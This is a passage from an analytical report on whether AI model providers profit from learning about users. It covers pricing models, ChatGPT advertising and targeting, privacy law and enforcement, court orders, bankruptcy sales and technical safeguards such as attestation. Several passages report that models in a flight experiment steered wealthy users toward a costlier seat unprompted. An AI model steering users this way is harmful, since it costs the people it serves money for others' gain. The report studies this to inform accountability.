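A program given 30 to 40 of one person's decisions predicted that person's other decisions better than any of the prompts and models the researchers tried, but what it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. Protecting users by asking them when they would want to be asked therefore requires the assistant to learn more about them.

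A limit on use is also harder to check than a limit on access. An auditor can confirm from a log that an agent never opened the tax email, but if the agent did open it, the auditor can't tell from a single recommendation whether the email made a difference. To find out, someone has to make the same request many times with and without the personal information, as Priyanshu and colleagues did. A traveler can do a rough version by repeating a flight search in a temporary chat without personalization. If a cheaper seat appears only there, the traveler has some reason to suspect that the profile affected the original results, though one comparison could easily differ by chance.

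## Whether providers gain or lose by staying ignorant

In Doval and Skreta's model, the seller avoids learning about its buyers because they look ahead and want a discount before they reveal their preferences. An assistant's provider has a similar reason to avoid learning only if its users say less, pay less or leave when they expect it to learn about them. If users don't react this way, a promise not to learn mostly costs the provider money.

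### When only some buyers look ahead

*Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller that faces two kinds of buyers and can't tell them apart. Sophisticated buyers consider how a purchase will affect later prices, while naive buyers accept any price they can afford today. The seller can't commit to ignoring what it learns.

The table applies their model to the earlier example of two sales, with valuations spread evenly from $0 to $100 and both sales counting equally. In the third row, the seller chooses at random between two prices after a refusal.

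| Share of buyers who look ahead | First price | Second price after a purchase | Second price after a refusal | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $57 | $57 | $29 | $57 |
| 50% | $59 | $59 | $35 | $47 |
| 70% | $27 | $60 | $25 or $30 | $44 |
| 100% | $30 | $60 | $30 | $45 |

A seller that commits to ignoring what it learns from the first sale earns $50 whatever the mix of buyers. In this example, the promise is worth making only if more than about 37% of buyers look ahead; otherwise, the seller earns more by using that information.

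Patel and colleagues find that the seller opens with a high price aimed at naive buyers unless more than about 63% of buyers look ahead. Above that share, it opens with a low price to win over these sophisticated buyers, which protects naive buyers too. A keen naive buyer pays $118 for two units in the second row, but less than $90 in the third row.

The seller earns less in the third row than in the last. A naive buyer refuses only when the price really is too high, so the presence of some naive buyers makes every refusal more believable. The seller then cuts the price more after a refusal, which gives sophisticated buyers more reason to refuse.

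Most people use an assistant far more than twice, and the pressure on the seller may be weaker in a long relationship. Immorlica and colleagues found an outcome in which the seller earns no revenue, but Patel and colleagues show that this outcome disappears once some buyers are naive. Patel and colleagues also find outcomes in which the seller learns about buyers and earns at least a fixed fraction of what it would earn with commitment, however few naive buyers there are. The fraction depends on how patient everyone is, so a binding promise could still be valuable.

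### How cautious people are

Experiments can test whether assistant users look ahead. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products and one personalized by AI. The personalized basket paid more at first but could lead to a loss later. For some participants, the loss would come from a leak of their data to an algorithm that then offered them a worse deal, and for others from a random surcharge of the same size. Everyone had already handed over their data, so any difference between the groups reflects how people feel about a leak, beyond the money it would cost them.

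When participants knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half chose personalization, whether the threat was a leak or a surcharge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, significantly fewer chose it when the threat was a leak than when it was a surcharge. This was true even when the data covered only preferences, such as attitudes to risk, with no demographic details.

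A provider could respond by learning less, but the experiment suggests the cheaper option of telling people exactly how large the risk is.

After choosing, participants bargained with the algorithm over 100 coins. It made one offer, and if they refused, both sides got nothing. The threat of a leak had no clear effect on how people bargained, and uncertainty about the odds made them less aggressive. The ratchet effect requires people to bargain harder, as Doval and Skreta's buyers do when they hold out for a discount. People who worry about their data may instead avoid the personalized product. The provider would then lose customers, but it wouldn't have to pay the remaining ones for what it learns about them.

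The memories that Dash and colleagues collected from regular ChatGPT users show little sign of such caution. ChatGPT's audience also kept growing after OpenAI introduced ads in February 2026. It had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, and more than 1.2 billion a year later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of trust, but it didn't publish the figures. None of this evidence shows whether people have become more careful about what they type, and people who don't know how the ads work have no reason to be more careful.

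### What each kind of revenue pays for

The calculation also includes how much a provider earns from knowing its users, which depends on who pays it and for what. Suppose 1,000 travelers ask an assistant for a flight to Chicago, and 100 of them are wealthy. Everyone will book the $91 seat if the assistant recommends it, but only the wealthy will book the $601 seat. The provider can also show each traveler one hotel ad. A budget hotel pays $1 per click and attracts 2% of ordinary travelers, while a luxury hotel pays $5 per click and attracts 2% of wealthy ones.

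| How the provider earns money | Revenue if it can't tell who is wealthy | Revenue if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions at $8 a month | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Ads at 1 cent per view | $10 | $10 |
| Ads paid per click | $18 | $28 |
| 5% commission on flights | $4,550 | $7,100 |

A provider that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra by steering users. It can still gain from learning about them, because an assistant that remembers users may keep them subscribed. A commission gives the provider the strongest incentive to steer, since it rises with the price of the seat. Ads fall in between, and how the provider gains from knowing about users depends on what the advertiser pays for.

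OpenAI's ads have moved toward the third row of the table. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that advertisers could bid per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). AdExchanger reported that Assad Awan, an OpenAI advertising executive, said per-click bidding would also give the company a reason to improve its targeting. By the end of August, most campaigns used either per-click bids or bids aimed at a result such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

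According to the same announcement, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. With more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week, that is less than $1 per user per year, compared with $96 for a year of Go, the cheaper of its paid plans. It is about 5% of the $20 billion OpenAI took in during 2025. Giving up personalization would cost OpenAI less than giving up ads, because it could still match ads to the current conversation.

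On those figures, a provider seems to lose little money by staying ignorant, but the ads had been running for less than 200 days, and for much of that time only in a few countries. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported an internal target of $2.4 billion in ad revenue for 2026. A promise not to personalize ads will cost more to keep if that revenue grows and better targeting brings in more of it.

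### How ChatGPT's advertising rules changed

OpenAI first described its advertising plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 16, 2026). It would test ads below answers when there was a relevant product "based on your current conversation". It promised that ads wouldn't influence answers and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. It also said users could turn personalization off, so it already had some personalization in mind.

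OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes matching ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. In 24 days, OpenAI had expanded its published description from one conversation to a user's history without breaking any of the January promises.

OpenAI then added more sources of data and more ways to use it. PPC Land reported that OpenAI's US privacy policy of April 30 was the first to state explicitly that the company receives purchase data from advertisers. In August, OpenAI launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and then in the rest of Europe. In October, it began showing ads while users wait for an image, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers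 had used them.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* still told users that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers never see their chats or memories. OpenAI doesn't place ads near sensitive topics, which it names as health, mental health and politics. Money isn't on that list or on Anthropic's lists of what Claude won't save.

### Whether the ads use past chats

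News reports in August seemed to contradict each other about whether OpenAI used people's history to personalize ads. Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, reported from Brazil that it did. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote that memories of earlier chats played no part, "at least not yet". OpenAI's own documents suggest that both were right, but about different users.

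Pogorelec's account matches an email to European users in which OpenAI wrote, according to PPC Land, "To begin, ads will not be personalised." OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on August 24, allows the company to use past chats for ads only with the user's consent. KIberblick's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) also traced the confusion to the difference between generic and personalized ads. The policy also covers the United Kingdom, but OpenAI's October rules delay personalized ads only in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

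| User | What OpenAI can use to choose an ad |
|---|---|
| Outside Europe, with personalization, memory and the past-chats setting on | The current chat, past chats, memories and earlier interactions with ads |
| Outside Europe, with personalization off | The current chat, general location and language |
| United Kingdom, if the user consents to personalized ads | The current chat, past chats, earlier interactions with ads and data from advertisers |
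| United Kingdom, if the user chooses generic ads | The current chat, location, time of day and device type |
| European Economic Area or Switzerland, at launch | The current chat, location, time of day and device type |
| Anyone on a Plus or Pro plan or in a temporary chat | Nothing, because OpenAI shows no ads |

The first row applies only where OpenAI offers personalized ads. *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*, by Wigington Intelligence, describes the personalization setting as on by default, at least under the US policy. If so, an American who never opens the settings is opted in without making a choice, while a British user has to opt in.

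The setting determines whether the traveler's March bonus can affect an ad in June. The setting makes no difference if the traveler mentions the bonus and asks for a flight in the same chat. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the ad system interprets what a user wants across several messages. Generic ads can therefore still reflect a good deal of personal information.

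ChatGPT users can avoid ads without paying, but they then get fewer messages and no image generation. This resembles the private version of a product in Dworczak and colleagues' model, except that users accept a worse service instead of a higher price. But ChatGPT can still learn about users who see no ads, because it can save memories about them whether or not they pay.

### Customer lists

Advertisers can also bring their own knowledge of a user. PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing this with a limited group by May 2026. For the 404 Media article *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) investigated the finished system by buying two ads that linked to an article about contractors who read ChatGPT conversations. Cox described the intended audience in ordinary language, as people discussing privacy or current technology.

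Cox found that an advertiser could also upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which identify individual phones. OpenAI checks the list against its users and lets the advertiser target the matches. It told Cox that it usually deletes the file within 24 hours, but didn't answer when asked whether it scrambles raw addresses on upload, as Meta does.

OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires at least 25,000 matches before an advertiser can target a list. Cox reported that advertisers could still use shorter lists to exclude people, but OpenAI's page rules out any use of them. The minimum is a form of pooling because it stops an advertiser from aiming an ad at one person.

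The advertiser can also multiply its bid for people on the list by anything from 0.1 to 10. An advertiser that normally bids up to $1 could bid up to $10 for a click from one of its best customers. OpenAI has a direct financial interest in being able to recognize that customer.

OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks, but an advertiser can learn more from a single click. Suppose an airline uploads a list of 100,000 frequent flyers, asks for its ad to be shown to them in conversations about expensive vacations, and links the ad to a web address used nowhere else. Anyone who arrives at that address is on the list and has probably just been discussing such a vacation. The airline could show that person its more expensive seats first without seeing the chat.

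Doval and Skreta's upstream firm would rather hide its customers' purchases completely, because keen buyers would otherwise demand a discount. Users of a free assistant can't ask for a lower price. They can use it less or leave, but only if they realize what a click reveals, and Cox suspects that most don't even know advertisers can target them by email address.

### Meta, and assistants without ads

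Meta has more uses for a conversation than OpenAI does. Chats with Meta AI shape people's feeds, so Meta can earn money from a chat even if the assistant never shows an ad. A promise not to learn from chats would therefore also cost Meta revenue on its other services.

Meta tried to personalize ads in Europe without asking permission, first by treating the ads as part of its contract with users and then by claiming a legitimate interest. Regulators rejected both arguments, according to Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*. That left consent as the only option, and OpenAI started with it. The two companies' European practices may therefore reflect the law more than a desire to know less about users.

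Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point. Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026) describes a $14 million Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Google also says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, although it sells a lot of advertising elsewhere.

Claude and Gemini both have memory, so both companies know things about their users. But without ads in the conversation, no advertiser pays for what the assistant knows. This removes one reason to steer users while keeping the benefits of memory, but it doesn't prevent unprompted steering like that in the Chicago case.

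A provider that goes without ads also needs another way to fund the service for people who don't pay. Digiday cites a report that about 35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users had Plus or Pro subscriptions, or roughly 4%. OpenAI argues that ads let it offer non-subscribers a better free service. If the alternative were a worse assistant or none, some of those users would be better off with ads, even ads that drew on their conversations.

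### Competition over memory and privacy

Competition could make ignorance either more or less attractive to a provider. The argument for learning is that users who value memory will leave a provider that forgets everything. Memory also makes it harder for users to leave, because a new assistant has to learn about them from the beginning.

Suppose memory is worth $6 a month to a user, and a rival would need six months of steady improvement to learn as much. Switching would cost the user about $18 in lost convenience. If the rival's service is otherwise $2 a month better, the user needs nine months to break even. Someone who cares mostly about the next few months will stay, so the first provider can show somewhat worse recommendations or more ads without losing that user.

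A user who could take the memory to another assistant wouldn't have this problem. Chen and colleagues argue that a platform which controls people's memories has no reason to make them portable, so its control sustains itself. They also find a drawback to portability. When more companies use a memory, the person it describes is more exposed and has less reason to keep it accurate, so there is less useful memory in the long run. These results are theoretical, checked on simulated data, and don't show how many people would switch assistants if moving were easy.

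A provider could gain by staying ignorant because some customers will pay for it. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment bid more for a label guaranteeing safe handling of their data than it was worth to them in money. But that label was perfectly reliable, and no real provider's promise is. Erlei and colleagues also cite field experiments in which many shoppers wouldn't pay even a small premium for privacy.

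A newcomer is in a good position to sell privacy. It has no stored memories to give up and no advertising revenue to lose, and users it doesn't remember can easily leave if it starts to treat them badly. But established providers can offer privacy as an option, as they do with temporary chats. OpenAI shows no ads in those, so a cautious user can ask a sensitive question there and keep using memory for everything else.

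Even a successful private rival might not lead the established provider to commit to ignorance, because the most cautious users would be the first to leave. Suppose half of a seller's 100 buyers look ahead, as in the second row of the first table. The seller would earn $50 per buyer by promising to ignore the first sale and $47 without the promise, so the promise would be worth making. If 30 of the buyers who look ahead move to a private rival, only 20 of the remaining 70, or 29%, look ahead. That is below the 37% at which the promise starts to pay, so the seller now earns more per remaining buyer by using what it learns about them than by promising to ignore it.

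## What can make a promise not to learn binding

A shop that stocks only two printers can learn little from which one a customer chooses, and every customer can see that. Users can't check an assistant provider's promise not to learn about them in the same way, because they can't see what the provider stores or what its model infers.

Suppose a provider would gain *G* by secretly breaking its promise and lose *L* if someone caught it, which happens with probability *p*. Keeping the promise pays only if

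*pL* > *G*.

A provider that could make an extra $5 from each of 10 million users by breaking its promise would gain $50 million. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the loss from being caught has to exceed $1 billion to deter the provider. If outsiders can check the promise well enough to raise that chance to 50%, a loss of just over $100 million is enough. A commitment device can therefore work by making a broken promise easier to detect or more expensive. It also matters whether the device covers receiving information, keeping it, inferring things from it or using it against the user.

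### Published policies and the FTC

A privacy policy can contain any of these promises, but the company can revise it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive business practice.

The agency also objects when companies rewrite their promises after collecting the data. It warned AI companies about this in February 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024). The agency said it may be unfair or deceptive to announce looser data practices only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to a policy, as quoted in the National Law Review.

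Companies have more freedom to change the rules for data they haven't collected yet. Suppose a provider promised in February not to use chats for ads and clearly announced in May that it would start. The FTC could object if the provider used the traveler's March message about the bonus for ads without asking for consent. It would have less reason to object if the provider used a message from June.

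The FTC applied this principle to 1Health, a company formerly called Vitagene that sold DNA health tests. The company had promised that customers could delete their data and that it would destroy their saliva samples soon after analysis. The FTC alleged that 1Health had no policy to make sure its laboratory destroyed the samples. It also alleged that the company changed its privacy policy in 2020 to allow data sharing with supermarket chains and supplement makers, and applied the change to existing customers without telling them.

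1Health settled the case for $75,000. The FTC's final order also required it to tell its laboratories to destroy samples they had held for more than 180 days. The company must get customers' express consent before sharing health data, including data from before the policy change. Any company that buys the business must agree to the order's terms.

The order makes later violations much more expensive. When the FTC announced the settlement in 2023, each violation of a final order could cost up to $50,120. 1Health had left nearly 2,400 health reports on a publicly accessible server. If it did so again and each report counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $120 million.

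A company may pay no fine the first time it breaks a privacy promise. In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating service OkCupid over allegations that it had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its own policy. The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but includes no fine, according to Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing*. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that, unlike many earlier orders, the settlement doesn't require a compliance program or a notice to users. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had concealed the sharing since September 2014.

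In both cases, outsiders came across evidence of the problem. A security researcher warned 1Health about its exposed files, and a news story revealed that another company had OkCupid's data. But a provider that used a saved memory to decide which flight to recommend might leave no evidence outside its own computers.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

European law restricts what companies do with personal data even if they have promised nothing. The GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation* requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it later in ways incompatible with them. A provider that collected a user's message in March to answer a question needs a legal basis, such as the user's consent, to reuse it in June to choose ads.

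OpenAI relies on users' consent to show ads based on past chats, and users can withdraw that consent. For generic ads, it relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. KIberblick points out that this is OpenAI's own account of the law, not a decision by a regulator or court.

The GDPR's other relevant principle, *data minimisation*, limits companies to the personal data they need for their stated purpose. This is a strong restriction if the purpose is to answer one question about flights, but a much weaker one if the purpose is to personalize every future answer, because almost anything a user says could help with that. But even for companies whose business is personalization, the EU's Court of Justice has set limits. In October 2024, it ruled in a case brought by the privacy activist Max Schrems against Meta that a social network can't use all the personal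 data it has for targeted ads without limits on time or type of data.

Both principles are easier to enforce against stored notes than against inferences during a conversation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), by two members of a law firm, explains that the law may treat an assistant's saved memories like an ordinary database, which people have rights to see, correct and delete. California's privacy law also expressly treats inferences that a company uses to profile someone as personal information. A saved note that the traveler is wealthy could therefore fall under these rules even if the traveler never said so. If the model never saves its guess, the traveler has nothing to request or correct.

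EU regulators can demand records and inspect a company's systems, so they can check much more than a user can. Fines for breaking the GDPR's basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a provider with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $800 million. If the provider had more than about a 6% chance of receiving that fine, the expected penalty would exceed the $50 million gain in the earlier example, although regulators often impose much less than the maximum.

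### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating exploitation itself. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system aims to materially distort the person's behavior, or does so in effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue.

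An assistant that recognized a user was desperately in debt and steered them into a ruinous loan could meet these conditions. The wealthy traveler to Chicago probably couldn't invoke the ban, since wealth isn't normally a vulnerability and an extra $510 is unlikely to count as significant harm to them. The ban's wording would also miss small losses spread across many users, which may be the most profitable kind of steering.

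The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. This matters for assistants because the models in the flight experiment steered users without being told to. The regulator would still have to show that the system exploited the vulnerability and changed what the person did.

### Rules on personalized prices

Lawmakers have recently paid more attention to *surveillance pricing*, or price discrimination based on personal data. Since 2022, the EU has required only that online sellers tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price. As in the earlier model of disclosed tracking, such disclosure could make a seller's commitment more believable without making buyers better off.

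Several American states and cities have gone further and banned the practice. The table shows the status of these bans as of the latest dates given in news reports.

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Sellers must disclose automated personalized prices | In force |
| New Jersey | Ban | Signed in July 2026 |
| Connecticut and Maryland | Bans | Enacted |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
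| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed by the City Council on November 12, 2026 |
| New York State | Ban with some exceptions | Passed by the legislature in June 2026, unsigned by the governor in mid-November |

Most of this comes from Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) describes New Jersey's ban in general terms, while MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) suggests it is narrower. A California lawmaker was also pushing for a ban in August, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*.

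Outsiders can check prices fairly easily. Smalley describes a reporter who changed a web browser's location and found that customers in San Francisco saw higher prices than customers in Phoenix for the same New York hotel rooms. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, mentions a television whose price in Target's app changed by $100 depending on whether the phone was in the store or its parking lot.

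Comparisons like these don't show why prices differ, and the company may be the only one that knows. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and major airlines, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

New York City's fine could be a strong deterrent. If a seller had more than a 10% chance of getting caught, overcharging one customer by $100 would earn it less than the expected fine. But the law allows genuine discounts, including loyalty programs and lower prices for students, so regulators will have to decide when a high list price with many personal discounts amounts to the banned practice.

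These rules also wouldn't have helped the traveler to Chicago, because steering didn't change the fares. A ban on personalized prices could even make steering more attractive, because a company that knows who is wealthy could still use that knowledge to choose which product to recommend.

### When a court orders a provider to keep data

A court can prevent a provider from keeping a sincere promise to delete a conversation. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, which the New York Times and other publishers wanted as possible evidence in their copyright infringement lawsuit. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) reports that the order covered even private chats.

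OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT's reply to a traveler who had deleted a message about a bonus, even though the traveler had nothing to do with the dispute.

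The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains the publishers had listed.

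The publishers then sought access to stored logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed, and in December refused to reconsider (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). Wang cited the removal of those details and a protective order that restricted use of the logs. In March 2026, the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

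Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for, among other things, allegedly deleting conversation logs. Litigation can therefore reverse a provider's usual incentive to keep a promise to delete data, because the provider may face penalties if a court decides that it destroyed evidence.

The order couldn't apply to text that OpenAI never stored. OpenAI told its customers that the order didn't affect businesses using its "zero data retention" service, because the company doesn't keep their prompts or answers. Not storing data is therefore a stronger commitment than deleting it after 30 days, although a court could perhaps order a company to start storing it.

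### When someone else buys the provider

A promise can also outlast the company that made it. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and planned to sell its assets. State attorneys general say it promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026). The company argues that its privacy policy already allows it to transfer the data (anoni.net community, *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

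A buyer offered $10 million for Character.AI's platform and nearly all of its private consumer data, including chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). That is less than 50 cents per account. Constantin reports that the buyer was set up only a day before Character.AI chose it. A buyer that new has no reputation to lose, so users have little reason to expect it to keep a promise that isn't legally binding.

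US bankruptcy law allows a court to approve a sale that conflicts with a company's privacy policy after an ombudsman has been appointed and the court has held a hearing, unless someone shows that the sale would break another law. In one case, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose an AI company's sale of children's data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. By the end of November, the court had ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

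The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) raises the related concern that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's limits on what children can do, because the company introduced them voluntarily. The 1Health order deals with this problem by binding any future owner, but users got that protection only after 1Health had allegedly broken its promises. Similarly, Chen and colleagues note that states negotiated deletion rights for customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe only after it went bankrupt.

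### Running the model on the user's device

Technical measures are meant to make some of these promises hard to break, rather than only punishing those who break them. The most direct is to run the assistant on the user's own phone or laptop. The provider sends the model to the device once, and the device then runs it to answer the user's questions without sending the text to the provider.

Outsiders can check much of this. A user can disconnect the device from the internet and see whether the assistant still works, and researchers can monitor what the assistant sends when the device reconnects. The provider could later release an update that uploads conversations, but anyone who examined the software or its network traffic might discover it.

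A phone can't run the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory at half a byte per parameter. At the same rate, a phone with 12 gigabytes could hold at most 24 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because other software needs memory too. An assistant on the device also has to contact outside companies to look up flights, so even if the traveler kept the bonus private, the search would reveal where and when they wanted to go.

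### Memory that the user holds

A less demanding option is to keep only the memory on the user's device. Software on the device stores notes about the user, selects the relevant ones and sends them with each request to a model on the provider's servers. After answering, the provider is supposed to discard what it received, while the device saves any new notes.

When the user holds the memory, they can read and edit all of it or take it to a different assistant. A court or a buyer of the provider can't get the notes from the provider unless the provider has kept copies. But the provider receives notes with every request and could gradually rebuild the memory. Dorri and Zwick observe that AI systems keep information by default and that companies have to design them to forget. User-held memory therefore needs another mechanism to show that the provider discards the notes.

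It may also weaken the provider's reasons to maintain the memory. In Chen and colleagues' model, a memory stays accurate only if the user keeps correcting it and the platform keeps investing in it. Suppose each side could spend $6 to add $10 to what the memory earns. Each would need more than 60% of the earnings to profit, and no split can give both that much. Chen and colleagues conclude that sharing rights works better than full ownership by either side. They also find that formal ownership matters less than whether people can move a memory and notice how companies use it.

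### End-to-end encrypted storage

A provider can store conversations without being able to read them. The user's device creates a secret key and encrypts each conversation with it before uploading. Only a device with the key can decrypt the conversation. Anyone who obtained the provider's stored copy through a court order or a purchase would still need the key to read it.

Encrypting on the user's device works well for messages between people, because the company carrying them doesn't need to read them. An assistant's model, however, can't answer a request without processing its text. If the model runs on ordinary servers, the provider has to decrypt the request there, and could copy the text before the device encrypts the conversation for storage. Researchers can inspect the app to check how it encrypts the history, but they can't learn from the app what happens on the provider's servers.

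### Cloud processing with attestation

*Attestation* addresses this gap by giving the user's device cryptographic evidence of which software a remote computer is running. Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for an Apple device to process itself. A request goes through the following steps:

1. The device receives a signed statement from each available server. The statement contains a digital fingerprint of the server's software, which would change if anyone altered the software.
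2. The device looks for that fingerprint in a public log of Apple's releases. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove or change old ones without leaving evidence. If the fingerprint isn't there, the device won't send the request.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it.
4. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. An anonymous credential shows that the request comes from a genuine user without identifying them.
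5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the data. It has no tools that would let Apple's staff log in and look at requests.

Attestation shows only that a server runs a particular piece of software. Someone has to examine that software to find out whether it deletes requests. Apple publishes the software for its servers so that outside researchers can do this, and pays them for reporting security flaws.

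To break the promise through software, Apple would have to either add the altered version to the public log, where researchers could find it, or change the phone's software to skip the check, which researchers might also notice. Ordinary users don't check anything themselves and rely on software from the same company that runs the servers. Even so, Apple is much more likely to get caught than if it had only a written policy.

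Apple could later replace the system with a less private one, but it couldn't apply the change to old conversations because the servers would already have deleted them. A privacy policy doesn't offer this protection while the company still has the data.

### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the security of the server's hardware. An attacker who extracts the secret key that signs the statements can make a server running other software look genuine. In 2025, academic researchers recovered signing keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors by attaching inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory and observing the encrypted data passing between them.

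These attacks required physical access to the server, and chip makers generally don't promise to protect against someone who has it. That limit is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but less reassuring when the promise not to learn has to bind the provider, which owns the servers and decides who can enter the building.

The attacks weren't on Apple's servers, which use its own chips. Apple also tries to make physical attacks less useful. It photographs components in detail before sealing each server, has an outside observer monitor the process, and routes requests so that an attacker who controls a few servers can't direct a particular person's requests to them. An attacker who wanted one traveler's messages might have to compromise a large part of the system, which would be more expensive and easier to notice.

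### How the devices compare

Technical devices mostly enforce promises about what information a provider receives and keeps. Only legal devices restrict how the provider uses what it knows, and they apply in limited cases.

| Device | Can outsiders check it? | What does breaking it cost? | Which promises does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | Rarely | Users' trust, and possibly an FTC case | Any that the provider makes |
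| FTC order | Partly, through the FTC | Up to $50,120 per violation in 2023 | Those named in the order |
| GDPR | Regulators can inspect, and users can request their data | Up to 4% of worldwide revenue, or €20 million if higher | Not to keep or use more than the purpose requires |
| AI Act ban | Partly, by testing the system | Up to 7% of worldwide revenue, or €35 million if higher | Not to use vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm |
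| Ban on personalized prices | Often, by comparing prices | Up to $1,000 per violation in New York City | Not to use data to set prices |
| Processing on the user's device | Yes, by monitoring what it sends | Discovery of altered software | Not to receive or keep |
| Memory held by the user | Only the user's copy | Little, unless combined with another device | Not to keep |
| End-to-end encrypted storage | The app, but not ordinary servers | Discovery of altered software | Not to keep readable copies |
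| Cloud processing with attestation | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Discovery of altered software, or the expense of a hardware attack | Not to keep or let staff read |

Combining commitment devices can cover more of the gaps. The user's phone or computer could hold the memory and send only the relevant notes to an attested server, which would delete them after answering. The provider could not then build a profile from past requests, but the user would still have an assistant that remembered them.

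### Steering by a system that keeps nothing

Even this combination wouldn't prevent steering during a conversation. If the traveler mentions the bonus to an assistant on an attested server and then asks for a flight, the model can still recommend the $601 seat, even if the server then deletes the conversation as promised and no employee reads it.

Running the model on the traveler's phone wouldn't solve the problem either. The provider would never receive the message, but it would have trained the model and written its instructions. If that training or those instructions led the model to recommend expensive seats to wealthy people, the provider could earn a commission on the booking without finding out why the traveler chose it.

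Researchers who inspect the published software could find an explicit instruction to favor flights that pay a commission. They would be less likely to find a tendency the model picked up in training, because it would be spread across the billions of numbers that make up the model. To find such a tendency, they would have to run repeated tests like those of Priyanshu and colleagues.

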